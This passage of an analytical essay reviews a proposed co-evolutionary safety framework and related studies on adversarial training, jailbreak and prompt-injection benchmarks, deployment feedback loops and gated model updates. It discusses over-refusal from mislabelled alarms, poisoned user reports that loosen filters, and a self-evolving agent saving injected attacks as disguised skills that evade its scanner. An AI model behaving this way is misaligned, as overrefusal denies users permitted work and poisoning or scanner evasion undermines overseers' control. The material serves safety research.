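In cross-evaluation, each defender with a moderate amount of search usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers could still beat earlier defenders. There was no sign of cycling. The defender's training data included games from every previous round, which protected it from forgetting. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the first eight attackers.

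But the ninth attacker won 42% of its games against this defender, even when the defender used 65,536 search steps before each move. (KataGo needs only 64 to play at a superhuman level.) Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker without access to the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into training the defender. It won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 steps. It too captured a ring, in a slightly different shape. These variations hardly matter to a human player, but the defender had apparently learned each shape separately instead of the general danger.

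More search did help against the new attacker. When the defender used 4,096 search steps, the attacker won only 4% of the games, and training the attacker further didn't improve its results. This modestly supports giving R²AI a slow defence that uses more computation on difficult cases, although the ninth attacker shows that more computation isn't always enough.

Tseng and colleagues expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go. The program is far better than its human opponents, an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and the rules determine the winner, so there is no verifier to fool. They argue that if repeated training fails in Go, it will probably be harder to make it work in open-ended applications.

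I think that conclusion is reasonable but not certain. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself, while a language model starts with a broad knowledge of human writing, which may help it see what different attacks have in common. A chatbot can also refuse a suspicious request, whereas a Go program has to move. KataGo's attackers could play as many practice games as they liked and look up the program's evaluation of any position, but a company can limit how often people query its model and suspend those who seem to be probing it. Even so, the Go results show that a defender can beat every earlier attacker in its own training loop and then lose most of its games to a new one.

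These results are also somewhat encouraging. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so a faster way of finding attacks would let the defender practise on many more of them. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing one, along with using PSRO and defences that change while an attacker is still learning to exploit them. R²AI's fast defence is meant to change in this way. It could keep the attacker from adapting to a fixed defence, provided the system notices the attack while it is still under way.

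## Can feedback from deployment be trusted?

R²AI also uses the attacks it detects in the real world to keep its simulated attacker relevant. Sun and colleagues call the world outside the laboratory "the ground truth for safety", but the system gets information about that world only through alarms, logs and complaints, each of which can be incomplete or wrong.

### From an incident to an update

In the invoice example, a customer reported a fraud committed with a doctored delivery schedule. In R²AI's design, such a case goes through six stages:

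1. An automatic monitor detects the failure, or a user reports it.
2. The system logs the interaction.
3. A person or a model labels the failure and assigns it to a category in a list of threat types, which the developers keep up to date.
4. The attacker trains on the case and learns to produce variations.
5. The fast defence gets a patch.
6. The slow defence trains on the case and its variations, together with many others.

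The biggest losses probably occur at the first stage, because the monitor is often the same kind of filter that let the attack through. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, an open guardrail model, on 100 unsafe prompts. The model blocked 72% of the plain prompts but did substantially worse on the same prompts disguised with three jailbreak methods that were new to it. Automatic detection is therefore weakest for new attacks, which are the most important ones for training the simulated attacker.

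Users can report what the monitor misses, but only if they notice the harm. Suppose the assistant misdirects 50 payments in a year and leaks confidential prices 500 times (all numbers invented). Suppliers who don't get their money complain, so the company learns of 40 of the misdirected payments. Hardly anyone notices a leak, so it learns of only 5 of those. An attacker trained on these reports would aim 89% of its simulated attacks at payments, although leaks are ten times as common. The company could estimate the true proportions by auditing a random sample of all interactions.

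Reports also arrive late. A supplier may complain only when a payment is overdue, perhaps 30 days after the fraud. The fast defence can't respond until the fraud is detected, so even if the company patches its filter within two hours of the complaint, the fraudster has had a month to repeat the trick.

The log can also lose information. A complete record of the fraud contains the supplier's bank details, which the company may have to remove before training on the record. Removing them could hide the mismatch between the old and new accounts, which was the best evidence of fraud.

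A wrong label then misdirects the update. If a reviewer labels the case "invoice fraud", the attacker will practise on invoices and the patch will cover invoices, leaving delivery schedules unprotected. If the reviewer labels it "change of bank account", the patch may block every supplier who changes banks.

### When most alarms are false

Even a verifier that seems accurate can produce mostly wrong labels when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 interactions are unsafe, and that the verifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

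$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of interactions that are unsafe, c is the share of unsafe ones that the verifier catches, and f is the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags.

| Situation, per 10,000 interactions | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Verifier catches every unsafe case | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| Verifier wrongly flags only 0.2% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
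| Only 0.1% of interactions are unsafe | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal more than catching more unsafe cases, which makes little difference. The last row shows a problem for any successful feedback loop. As the defences improve, unsafe interactions become rarer, so a growing share of the alarms they learn from are false.

A verifier is more likely to flag an honest request if it resembles an attack, so training may not average out these errors as it might random ones. Suppose a verifier checks 240 notices of new bank accounts, of which 40 are fraudulent and 200 are honest, and flags all the fraudulent ones and 120 of the honest ones. Only 17% of the notices are fraudulent, but the labels mark 67% as unsafe. A filter that can't tell the notices apart by their wording will learn that such notices are usually dangerous, and block them all. The labels cause this over-refusal,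 which can happen even if the training objective gives the right weight to usefulness.

People could check the 288 alarms in the first row before any training, which would take 24 hours of work at five minutes each. Checking them would remove the false alarms but wouldn't recover the 10 unsafe interactions the verifier missed, which are among the 9,712 it passed. A random audit of 1,000 of those 9,712 would find about one unsafe interaction.

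The same arithmetic applies in the simulation. If 1% of 10,000 simulated attacks succeed, the attacker gets 90 rewards for real successes and 198 for failures that the verifier misread as successes. Training makes both kinds of attack more common. The misread attacks have something in common, such as a phrase that the verifier always flags, so the attacker can learn to produce them. The defender then loses reward for behaving correctly. GPT-Red's validity checks are meant to stop some of this, though its attackers still found ambiguities to exploit.

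*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) tests removing some of the protections against these problems from FATE, a method that trains an agent on its own failures. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, the agent trained with the full method completed 39.2% of tasks, while one trained without the objective that discourages over-refusal completed 30.2%. Dropping that objective didn't make the agent safer either, since attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% under the full method. Removing the step in which the verifier re-scores results raised the attack success rate to 62.1%, so a verifier can evidently be useful even if it makes mistakes.

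### Letting the environment decide

For some tasks, the environment shows whether a defence worked. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set an attacking agent against a repairing agent on a pharmacy management web application with ten known vulnerabilities. The application's code improved from round to round, while both agents' weights stayed fixed.

The attacker breaks in and reports where the fault is. The repairing agent finds the fault in the code, writes a patch and restarts the application. The system then repeats the attack and tests whether the application still works. The second test is essential because the repairing agent could also stop the attack by deleting the targeted page, much as a chatbot could stop attacks by refusing every request.

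Huang and colleagues therefore count a repair as a success only if the attack fails and the service survives. By this measure, the system had repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities after five rounds. It never disrupted the service, whereas a comparison system, whose agents simply cooperated, did so in up to 60% of cases. They credit the attacker's precise reports, which let the repairing agent avoid indiscriminate changes. However, there were only ten vulnerabilities, so 90% means nine repairs. Repeating an attack also shows only that this attack no longer works, and a variation might still succeed.

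The same kind of loop improved a chatbot's guardrail, which gained new rules after each successful jailbreak. After four rounds, the guardrail stopped 45% of the newest attacks, up from none, and the attacker needed an average of 11.09 turns to get through, up from 1.50. The guardrail rarely blocked harmless prompts. The lack of a clear test for harmful text may not be why the success rate was lower in this experiment, because the two experiments differ in other ways. The jailbreaker could keep inventing attacks on the updated guardrail, while the application had a fixed list of faults.

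SafeEvolve, in which Mao and colleagues improve an agent's instructions and then its weights, applies outcome checks to a wider range of tasks. Language models write small simulated environments as Python programs, each with a user request, tools and scoring rules. When the agent finishes, the verifier applies the rules to the trajectory, the record of everything the agent did and saw. It checks whether the agent completed the legitimate task, whether the attack achieved its goal, and whether the tool calls were valid. If the attack came through a document or a web page, the agent gets a bonus if it both finishes the task and resists the attack.

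By contrast, *SHE* (2026), the earlier system that SafeCoEvo outperformed, relies on the judgement of a model, GPT-5.5, which diagnoses the agent's failures and writes the corrections. On one of the two benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.5 also judges whether the corrected agent is safe. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harm, it will neither correct that harm nor count it as a failure. The other benchmark, AgentHarm, uses GPT-4o as its judge, so it is a more independent test.

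Rules avoid this problem but can be too literal. In one of Mao and colleagues' cases, a user asks an agent to book a particular hotel if its rating is high enough, and an attacker plants an instruction to recommend a different one. The untrained agent repeats the recommendation in its written reasoning but books the right hotel and doesn't mention the other one in its final answer. Repeating the recommendation may be a warning sign, but the verifier counts the attack as a success even though the user got what they asked for.

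Rule-based rewards aren't sufficient for good training either. Mao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on the same rewards but without the improved instructions and procedures:

| | Untrained | Rewards alone | SafeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 60.04% | 26.48% | 56.77% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 2.37% | 1.77% | 0.79% |
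| AgentHarm, harm score | 56.45 | 63.82 | 12.27 |
| AgentHarm, score on harmless tasks | 83.09 | 85.30 | 71.31 |

When trained with rewards alone, the agent became much less useful under attack and did more harm when asked to. Mao and colleagues attribute this to unstable supervision. The agent's score on harmless AgentHarm tasks also rose, and with another model the scores on harmful and harmless tasks both rose by about 20 points, so the training may have made the agents better at carrying out requests of any kind. SafeEvolve avoided most of this damage, but its lower score on harmless tasks suggests that it sometimes refuses harmless requests.

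SafeEvolve gets its trajectories from simulators and can detect failures without waiting for anyone to complain. Developers could check a deployed assistant the same way only where they can state the right outcome in advance. They can write a program that checks whether a payment went to an approved account, whether a password left the company's network, whether an agent deleted a protected file or whether a patched service still runs. No such program can settle whether medical advice is reckless, whether an explanation gives real help to someone building a weapon, or whether a refusal was justified, because those questions depend on context and on what people consider acceptable. In many cases, a program can settle only part of the question. It can confirm that the assistant changed a supplier's account, for example, but someone may have to judge whether an ambiguous email from an employee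 authorised the change.

### Poisoned feedback

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but a system that learns from its users also lets outsiders deliberately influence its defences. A fraudster could report blocked frauds as false alarms so that retraining makes the filter more lenient. A competitor could report a rival's legitimate invoices as fraud until the filter blocks them.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) surveys the risks to agents that change their own weights, memory or tools without human approval for each change. A prompt injection affects an ordinary agent only until the session ends. A self-evolving agent may store the injected instruction in its memory or train on it, so a single injection can have a lasting effect. According to Lin and colleagues, someone with only a user's access can then do damage that would normally require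 tampering with the system before its release. Replay could prolong this damage by repeatedly returning a poisoned record to the training data along with the genuine lessons.

Poisoning can also reinforce itself, because a false record makes the system worse at recognising the next one. R²AI is exposed to this because Sun and colleagues expect its internal evaluators to improve as part of the loop. If the verifier trains on the fraudster's reports, it will start to confirm them. The error can then spread to later versions that inherit the weights or the archive, and to other agents that share the same memory. In R²AI, it could also spread to the fast defence when that defence learns from the slow one's judgements.

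Even without an attacker, an agent's self-improvement can lead it into harmful behaviour that nobody intended. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases.

Lin and colleagues tested two open-source agent frameworks with 40 attacks, running each attack three times. One framework, Hermes, regularly reviews its recent interactions and turns them into skills, small programs it can use later. Hermes saved all 40 attacks as skills. It doesn't run its security scanner on skills it writes itself. When the same attacks arrived by the ordinary installation route, where the scanner does run, the scanner blocked one. The agent had rewritten the harmful instructions as ordinary-looking code, which made them hard to recognise.

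The other framework, OpenClaw, holds each proposed change in a queue until a person approves it. None of the 40 attacks got past the queue without approval. Lin and colleagues call this a 100% block rate, which is too generous, because the result doesn't show how many of the proposals a busy reviewer would have approved. A disguised skill that can fool a scanner can probably fool some people too.

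The failures in Hermes suggest several safeguards, and some of the systems already described use them:

- **Record where each lesson came from.** If a source turns out to be malicious, the developers can find everything that it contributed. Hermes doesn't keep such records.
- **Limit how quickly the system changes.** Hermes has no cap on the number of skills it creates. A limit on how much any one user can contribute would also make false reports less effective.
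- **Wait for a pattern to recur.** *SHE* adds a lesson to its long-term safety memory only if the problem remains unresolved after two rounds or comes back after a correction. This filters out isolated errors but not a persistent liar, and it delays the response to real attacks.
- **Test every change before using it.** SafeEvolve does this by running the old and new versions of its instructions on the same tasks.
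- **Keep earlier versions.** SafeEvolve stores each accepted change with the evidence for it and the conditions for undoing it.

R²AI's reset mechanism relies on trusted earlier versions, but the developers have to know which versions to trust. Suppose a false report enters in round 3 and they discover it in round 9. Restoring the version from round 2 removes the report's effects along with six rounds of genuine lessons. With good records, they could instead retrain the round 2 version on everything except the false report. A false report's effects are much easier to remove from written rules, which developers can delete one at a time, than from weights.

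The tests also need protection. If user reports feed both the defences and the tests, poisoned reports can weaken a defence and also hide the damage. Lin and colleagues point out that a system has no fixed reference point for detecting drift if every part of it can change. Developers could keep one set of tests and one verifier outside the loop, and change them only by hand. These would gradually become outdated, but not in a direction an attacker had chosen.

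### A guardrail that learns from live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed system that closely resembles R²AI's incident path. A guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters classifies conversations in a live product, while a second system monitors the same traffic for two kinds of failure: new forms of jailbreak and harmful subjects that the guardrail doesn't cover. Once a failure is confirmed, three agents prepare an update. Material that fails validation goes back for repair, and if the retrained guardrail misses its target, the agents generate more training data. The new version then replaces the old one, and the next confirmed failure starts another update.

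The guardrail went through six such rounds, which is good evidence that a company can run this kind of loop repeatedly on a real product. The experiments cover six threats that emerged along the way (three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects). They can't show how many other threats the system never found, because an undetected threat enters neither the training data nor the tests.

Stronger evidence would come from running the first and latest versions on the same new traffic and having people check a random sample of the conversations both versions passed. OpenAI's work on its browser agent doesn't provide this evidence, because the attacks it describes came from an automated red teamer, not from incidents involving users.

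## What would it take for safety to scale with capability?

A company can repair its guardrail after every confirmed incident and still fall behind if the model behind the guardrail gains new abilities faster than the repairs arrive. R²AI's central claim is that co-evolution prevents this by making safety scale with capability. The claim could mean any of three things:

- More capable models get better scores on safety tests.
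- The expected harm stays below a fixed limit, however capable the models become.
- The strongest attackers in the real world succeed no more often against new models than they did against old ones.

Suppose the company replaces its invoice assistant with a more capable one that also negotiates contracts (the numbers are invented).

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks that succeed | 10% | 5% |
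| The best real fraudster's attacks that succeed | 20% | 30% |
| Average loss per successful attack | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from 100 attacks by this fraudster | $20,000 | $300,000 |

The new assistant has a better safety score, yet the fraudster succeeds more often and the expected loss is 15 times as high. If the fraudster's success rate had instead fallen to 10%, the defence would have improved relative to the attacker, but the expected loss would still have risen to $100,000. The company could cap every payment at $500 to keep the expected loss below its old level without improving the assistant.

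Sun and colleagues use all three meanings. They compare models' capability scores with their safety scores, argue that a system can stay within a fixed safety margin, and write that no system is robustly safe unless it performs reliably in the real world. Evidence for rising scores is the easiest to get, but it doesn't establish that a system can stay within the margin or that it performs reliably in the real world.

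### The AI-45° Law

The comparison of scores goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier position paper from the same laboratory, which proposed that capability and safety should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, successive models should then move along a 45-degree line. Sun and colleagues tolerate short dips below the line, but think long ones make a catastrophe more likely and that staying above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. They add "yellow lines", which warn that capability has begun to outpace safety, and "red lines", which mark irreversible, catastrophic risks.

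Yang and colleagues state the law without giving units for either axis, but the angle of a line depends on the units. For example, we could score the safety of three invented models by the percentage of attacks they resist, or on a scale that starts at 50 and adds 10 points each time the ASR halves.

| Model | Capability | Attack success rate | Safety as attacks resisted | Safety in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
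| First | 50 | 10% | 90 | 50 |
| Second | 60 | 5% | 95 | 60 |
| Third | 70 | 2.5% | 97.5 | 70 |

On the first scale, safety rises by 5 points and then by 2.5 while capability rises by 10 each time. The line climbs at 27 degrees, then at 14, so the models seem to be breaking the law. On the second scale, the same models follow it exactly. In general, if someone replaces the safety score s with g(s) and the capability score c with h(c), the slope becomes

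$$\frac{g'(s)}{h'(c)}\cdot\frac{ds}{dc}$$

With a suitable g, any smoothly rising curve becomes a 45° line. Progress on the capability axis also depends on the choice of scale. If successive models can complete one-hour, two-hour and then four-hour tasks, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours.

Sun and colleagues plot leading models from several companies and find that the models score much higher on capability than on safety. The gap depends on how hard each test is, so it doesn't show that safety lags behind capability. A model may get 80% on a mathematics test and 60% on a safety test simply because the safety test is harder.

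The law would constrain developers if they fixed both scales in advance and had a reason for choosing them. If they measured safety by expected harm, for example, the law would become a rule about risk. The red lines are easier to use because they concern particular outcomes rather than a slope.

### A valid argument with a demanding premise

Sun and colleagues support the claim with a proof by induction. $A_t$ is the AI system at step t of its development, M is the safety margin (the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe), and C is the co-evolutionary update that turns one version into the next. They assume that

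$$A_{t_0}\in M \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t\in M \;\Rightarrow\; A_{t+1}=C(A_t)\in M$$

Suppose the system is in the safety margin $M$ at some time $t_0$, and that every update to a system in $M$ produces another system in $M$. Then, by induction, all later systems are also in $M$.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. How hard the first premise is to satisfy depends on M. If M requires a safe response to every possible prompt, none of the defenders trained so far would qualify. If it requires only an ASR below 10% on a certain benchmark, several would, but then the conclusion is only that later versions will also stay below 10% on that benchmark.

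The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Anyone who doubts that a system can remain safe through years of updates doubts this premise. Sun and colleagues call both premises plausible and describe the second as an assumption, but they don't show that any particular update procedure satisfies it.

The formula also leaves out capability. An "update" that changes nothing satisfies the second premise, because the system keeps whatever behaviour it had. A proof that safety scales would have to assume that C both keeps the system in M and makes it more capable. These two requirements may conflict, because the easiest way to keep a system safe is often not to change it.

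### When each update is only probably safe

No developer can be certain that an update is harmless. If each update preserves safety with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n updates all do so is $p^n$. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37.

| Chance that one update preserves safety | 10 updates | 100 updates | 365 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 3% |
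| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 69% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

The last column could describe a filter that changes every day for a year. The main advantage of R²AI's fast defence is that it can change often, but each change could introduce a mistake. Adding a single rule is presumably less risky than retraining a large model, so the two defences would have different values of p.

Failures at different updates may not be independent either. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the method has a flaw that shows at the first update, and otherwise it never fails. The chance of getting through 100 updates without a failure is then 99%. But a developer would need a reason to think that failures cluster like this.

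If independent updates each carry the same risk of failure, one will almost certainly fail eventually. To keep the total risk low indefinitely, the risk per update has to shrink even as the system becomes more powerful and harder to check. For example, if the first update has a 1% chance of failure and each later update has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

High reliability is also difficult to demonstrate. To support a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a developer would have to observe about 300 updates without a failure.

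### Resetting after a failure

Sun and colleagues accept that AI systems will inevitably meet situations that take them outside the safety margin. To handle these, they use reset-and-recover, which halts the system and rebuilds it from trusted earlier versions. They start from the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Earlier versions of the system act as extra slices. The operators redefine M to account for the new threat, and the induction starts again from a rebuilt version that satisfies the new M.

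This replaces the conclusion that the system never leaves M with the weaker one that it comes back. Suppose each update takes a safe system out of M with probability ε, and the operators detect an unsafe system and reset it before the next update with probability d. In the long run, the share of time it spends outside M is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+d}$$

With ε = 1% and d = 50%, the system is unsafe about 2% of the time. If d is only 5%, that rises to 17%. If nobody can detect the failure, the system eventually leaves M and stays outside it. Since automatic monitors are weakest against new attacks, d is likely to be lowest for the failures that are most important for R²AI to catch. An undetected failure also undermines the next step of the argument, because the second premise applies only to systems that are already safe. The operators may also save the unsafe version as a trusted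 one.

Faster detection doesn't help with harm that is immediate and irreversible, so safety depends on preventing the first instance. If each of 100 updates has a 1% chance of failure, and 5% of failures cause such harm, the chance of at least one irreversible harm is about 5%, even if operators reset the system within seconds.

An old version may also have the weakness that caused the failure, since the tests it passed didn't include the new attack. In the invoice example, going back to last month's assistant wouldn't stop the fraud if that version would also have accepted the doctored delivery schedules. The operators then need a new repair, and may have to do without the system until they have one. Keeping an old version to go back to is still a sensible precaution for visible and reversible failures.

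### What the second premise needs

For an update to keep a more capable system in M, and for this to amount to real safety, at least five things have to be true:

1. M covers the new capabilities. If an assistant learns to sign contracts, the margin needs conditions about contracts, which the old version never had to meet.
2. The simulated attacker finds the weaknesses that real attackers would find. In the Go experiments, the defender beat the attackers from eight rounds of training and then lost most of its games to a new one.
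3. The verifier remains accurate as the system's responses become more complicated.
4. Repairs work against more than the attacks that prompted them. DACE's benefit shrank as the test attacks became less like those in its training.
5. Later training for capability doesn't undo the repairs.

A failure of any one of these can break the induction. The first and third become harder as the model improves, as researchers pointed out well before R²AI.

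### Safety–capability parity

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. For each of 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' red teaming, at least one attack worked. On a further 317 requests, the success rate was 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

They explain these failures in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where an attack makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model learned a skill in its broad general training that its much narrower safety training never covered, so it uses the skill without the usual caution.

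Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger fixes neither problem. The first comes from what training rewards, and the second may get worse because a larger model has more skills that safety training doesn't cover. They saw the second problem with requests in an unusual format, which GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand. GPT-4 understood them and followed them with fewer safeguards. Role-play attacks, however, worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

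Attacks can combine skills, so the number of possible attacks can grow faster than the number of skills. Ten skills make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If a developer doubled both a model's skills and its safety training, the training would cover a smaller share of the pairs, unless it generalised from some pairs to others.

The proposed remedy is safety–capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read a certain format can't detect harmful requests written in it. This is a problem for R²AI's fast defence, which uses little compute because it is simpler than the model behind it. The slow defence has parity almost automatically because it is the answering model itself. Anthropic's probe may help filters avoid this problem, because it reads the answering model's internal activity and can therefore use that model's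 interpretation of the request. R²AI's attacker and verifier would also need parity, or the loop won't find and recognise failures that involve the model's newest skills.

A safety filter may need to be as capable as the assistant it protects, though that may not be enough. A filter built from the same model would understand every request the assistant understands, but it might also share the assistant's blind spots.

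### Are the more capable models of 2026 safer?

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, give science scores (GPQA-Diamond) and safety results for four recent models before any additional safety training.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond correct | WildJailbreak ASR | X-Teaming ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.37% | 35.15% | 98.74% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 83.84% | 11.05% | 80.50% |
| Safin-1 | 72.22% | 2.10% | 64.78% |
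| Ministral-3-14B | 71.21% | 85.15% | 100.00% |

The model with the best science score is the second easiest to attack on both safety tests, and the model with the second-lowest science score is the hardest. Four models from four developers aren't enough to establish a general trend, especially since Safin-1's developers built it with safety in mind. But these results do show that a high science score alone doesn't make a model robust.

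The safety ranking of leading models also depends on the kind of attack. *Safin-1.5* (2026), by the Safin Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that X-Teaming succeeded on 84.85% of requests against Claude Opus 5 and 56.69% against GPT-5.6-Luna, a version of GPT-5.6. In the earlier comparison on prompt injections, Claude Opus 5 was far more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI-45° Law requires a single safety axis, which would have to weigh these results against each other.

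DACE includes results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Before training, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded slightly more often against the larger model. After training with DACE, it succeeded only about half as often against the larger model as against the smaller. Larger models may therefore be no safer on their own but benefit more from safety training. If this held generally, it would support R²AI's case, but the evidence comes from single runs on two model sizes.

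More capable models can also make better attackers. When Wang and colleagues trained their attacker, a reasoning model did far better than a non-reasoning model of the same size. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red better than its predecessors did, but people will use later models to attack it.

### ReSI puts a gate on every update

ReSI is the closest test of the second premise so far. Four of the original R²AI paper's five authors worked on it. It tries to improve a model's safety in rounds, each with three stages:

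1. Three automated attack methods (DARWIN, MAGIC's attacker and a newer system called JailbreakSkill) attack the current model. The system keeps the attacks that succeed.
2. In small trials, the system combines each source of attacks with different training methods. One method, for instance, teaches the model to criticise its own unsafe answers, while another pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar. Up to two of the most promising combinations go through to the next stage.
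3. The system trains full versions and revises them if they fall short. If a version refuses too much, the system adds harmless requests. If it follows instructions less well, the system adds ordinary tasks or trains it more gently. GPT-4o helps choose the revisions.

A candidate replaces the current model only if it passes a gate with three conditions:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(D')<\mathrm{ASR}(D_t),\qquad B(D')\ge B(D_0)-3,\qquad I(D')\ge I(D_0)-3$$

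Here D′ is the candidate, $D_t$ the current model and $D_0$ the original one. B is the percentage of harmless requests the model fully answers, and I is its score for following instructions. The system compares B and I with the original model's scores because, if each round could lose three points relative to the last, ten rounds could lose 30. If several candidates pass, the system picks the one with the largest drop in ASR. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

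The gate tests every update against the second premise. If the measurements are right, no update can make the model fail the test's conditions, even if the search for improvements is poor. But these conditions are much narrower than real safety, and the system can satisfy them by not updating at all.

The table shows the success rates of X-Teaming, which played no part in training the models or choosing between candidates. The last column gives the results when Zheng and colleagues trained the same models with MAGIC alone, which they couldn't do for Safin-1.

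| Model | Updates accepted | Before | After ReSI | After MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.50% | 16.98% | 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100.00% | 27.67% | 78.62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.74% | 37.74% | 97.48% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.78% | 43.40% | – |
| Average | | 86.01% | 31.45% | |

The models became much more resistant to an attack method they had never trained against, which is good evidence that repairs can generalise, the fourth requirement. MAGIC's co-evolution did just as well as ReSI on Qwen but hardly helped DeepSeek. Choosing the training method separately for each model seems to have made ReSI more dependable.

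X-Teaming's success rate may understate the remaining danger because the judge scores responses from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. A response scored 4 already contains explicitly prohibited content. The same judge, GPT-4o, also selected the attacks for training and helped determine which candidates passed the gate, so the final results lack an independent check.

The four models received only eight accepted updates in total, far fewer than the roughly 300 that would support a reliability of 99%. Zheng and colleagues report that each model's loop stopped because no candidate in the next round passed the gate. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's results, because its three accepted updates had already used up the default limit of three rounds.

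The paper gives the main test results only for the original and final models, so we can't tell how much the second and third rounds added or whether progress was slowing down. It describes only Qwen's second round in more detail. In that round, a fully trained candidate scored 92% on instruction following, six points below the original model, and failed the gate. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 96% and reduced the success rate of H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's reasoning about safety, from 26% to 4%. Training for longer made the candidate slightly easier to attack, so the system kept the earlier version.

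The gate's tests are so small that a candidate can pass by luck, and this becomes more likely as the system tries more candidates. The gate normally measures ASR on 128 requests and counts even one fewer successful attack as an improvement. If the current model's ASR on these requests is already below 5%, the gate uses 50 H-CoT requests instead and lets the ASR on the original 128 rise by up to two points. It checks over-refusal on 50 requests and allows the model to refuse at most one more than before.

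Many of these test questions reappear in the final evaluation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results for H-CoT, over-refusal and instruction following are therefore not independent evidence. The gate can also miss losses it doesn't measure, such as the drop in Ministral's GPQA-Diamond score from 71.21% to 66.16%.

ReSI's largest limitation as a test of scaling is that nobody made the models more capable between rounds. The search procedure and the evaluation also stayed fixed. ReSI shows that a developer can make an existing model considerably safer while checking each step, but it doesn't test whether those repairs would last through the next round of capability training, or whether the same gate would detect the dangers of a new skill.

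### Safin-1.5 and the survival of repairs

*Safin-1.5* tests part of the fifth requirement. Safin-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. The Safin Team wanted to remove Safin-1's hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity and keep it from returning during later training.

They added 16 experts to the 256 in each layer and trained the model so that hazardous knowledge moved into the new ones. They then deleted these experts and cleaned up what remained with RMU, an existing method for removing knowledge. For later training, they put the deleted experts back so that any hazardous material in the new data would again go mainly to them. They deleted these experts again before release.

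The table shows scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model got 82.6% and guessing would get 25%. All three versions went through the same ordinary post-training.

| Method | After removal | After post-training | Share of the removal that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 56.9% | 81.7% | 3.4% |
| Removable experts, left out of post-training | 36.2% | 64.0% | 40.0% |
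| Removable experts, put back for post-training | 36.2% | 40.8% | 90.0% |

With RMU alone, nearly all the dangerous knowledge came back. For cybersecurity, 43.6% of the removal survived, compared with 89.9% for the full method. These results suggest that developers can't assume a repair will last, but may be able to design a model so that it does.

The method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82.3% to 80.2%. Developers also have to keep a copy of the model that retains its dangerous knowledge, and someone could steal it. They need to know in advance which knowledge is hazardous, so the method wouldn't help with a danger nobody has identified. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model's resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injections would survive the same training, because resisting manipulation is different from forgetting facts.

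The Safin Team then applied ReSI to this model to produce Safin-1.5, training the full version and testing the version without the removable experts.

| | Safin-1 | With removable experts, before ReSI | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming ASR | 64.78% | – | 32.08% |
| H-CoT ASR | 82.00% | 64.00% | 14.00% |
| HarmBench ASR | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 88.40% | 95.20% | 86.80% |
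| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 85.58% | 92.61% | 87.06% |

Compared with Safin-1, the new model is much harder to attack with X-Teaming and only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. But the middle column shows that ReSI itself lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 8.4 points and instruction following by about 5.6. If the gate used the ReSI paper's three-point tolerance, it accepted a candidate that had lost more than the tolerance allowed. A small or unrepresentative set of test questions could explain this.

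*Safin-1.5* also adds a tool that translates a problem into formal logic and constructs a proof that a computer can check. This might one day support R²AI's first premise, that a system starts out verifiably safe. So far, the Safin Team has tested it only on logic puzzles, where the system answered 91.80% correctly. Proving that an assistant is safe would also require a definition of "safe" in formal logic that leaves out nothing important.

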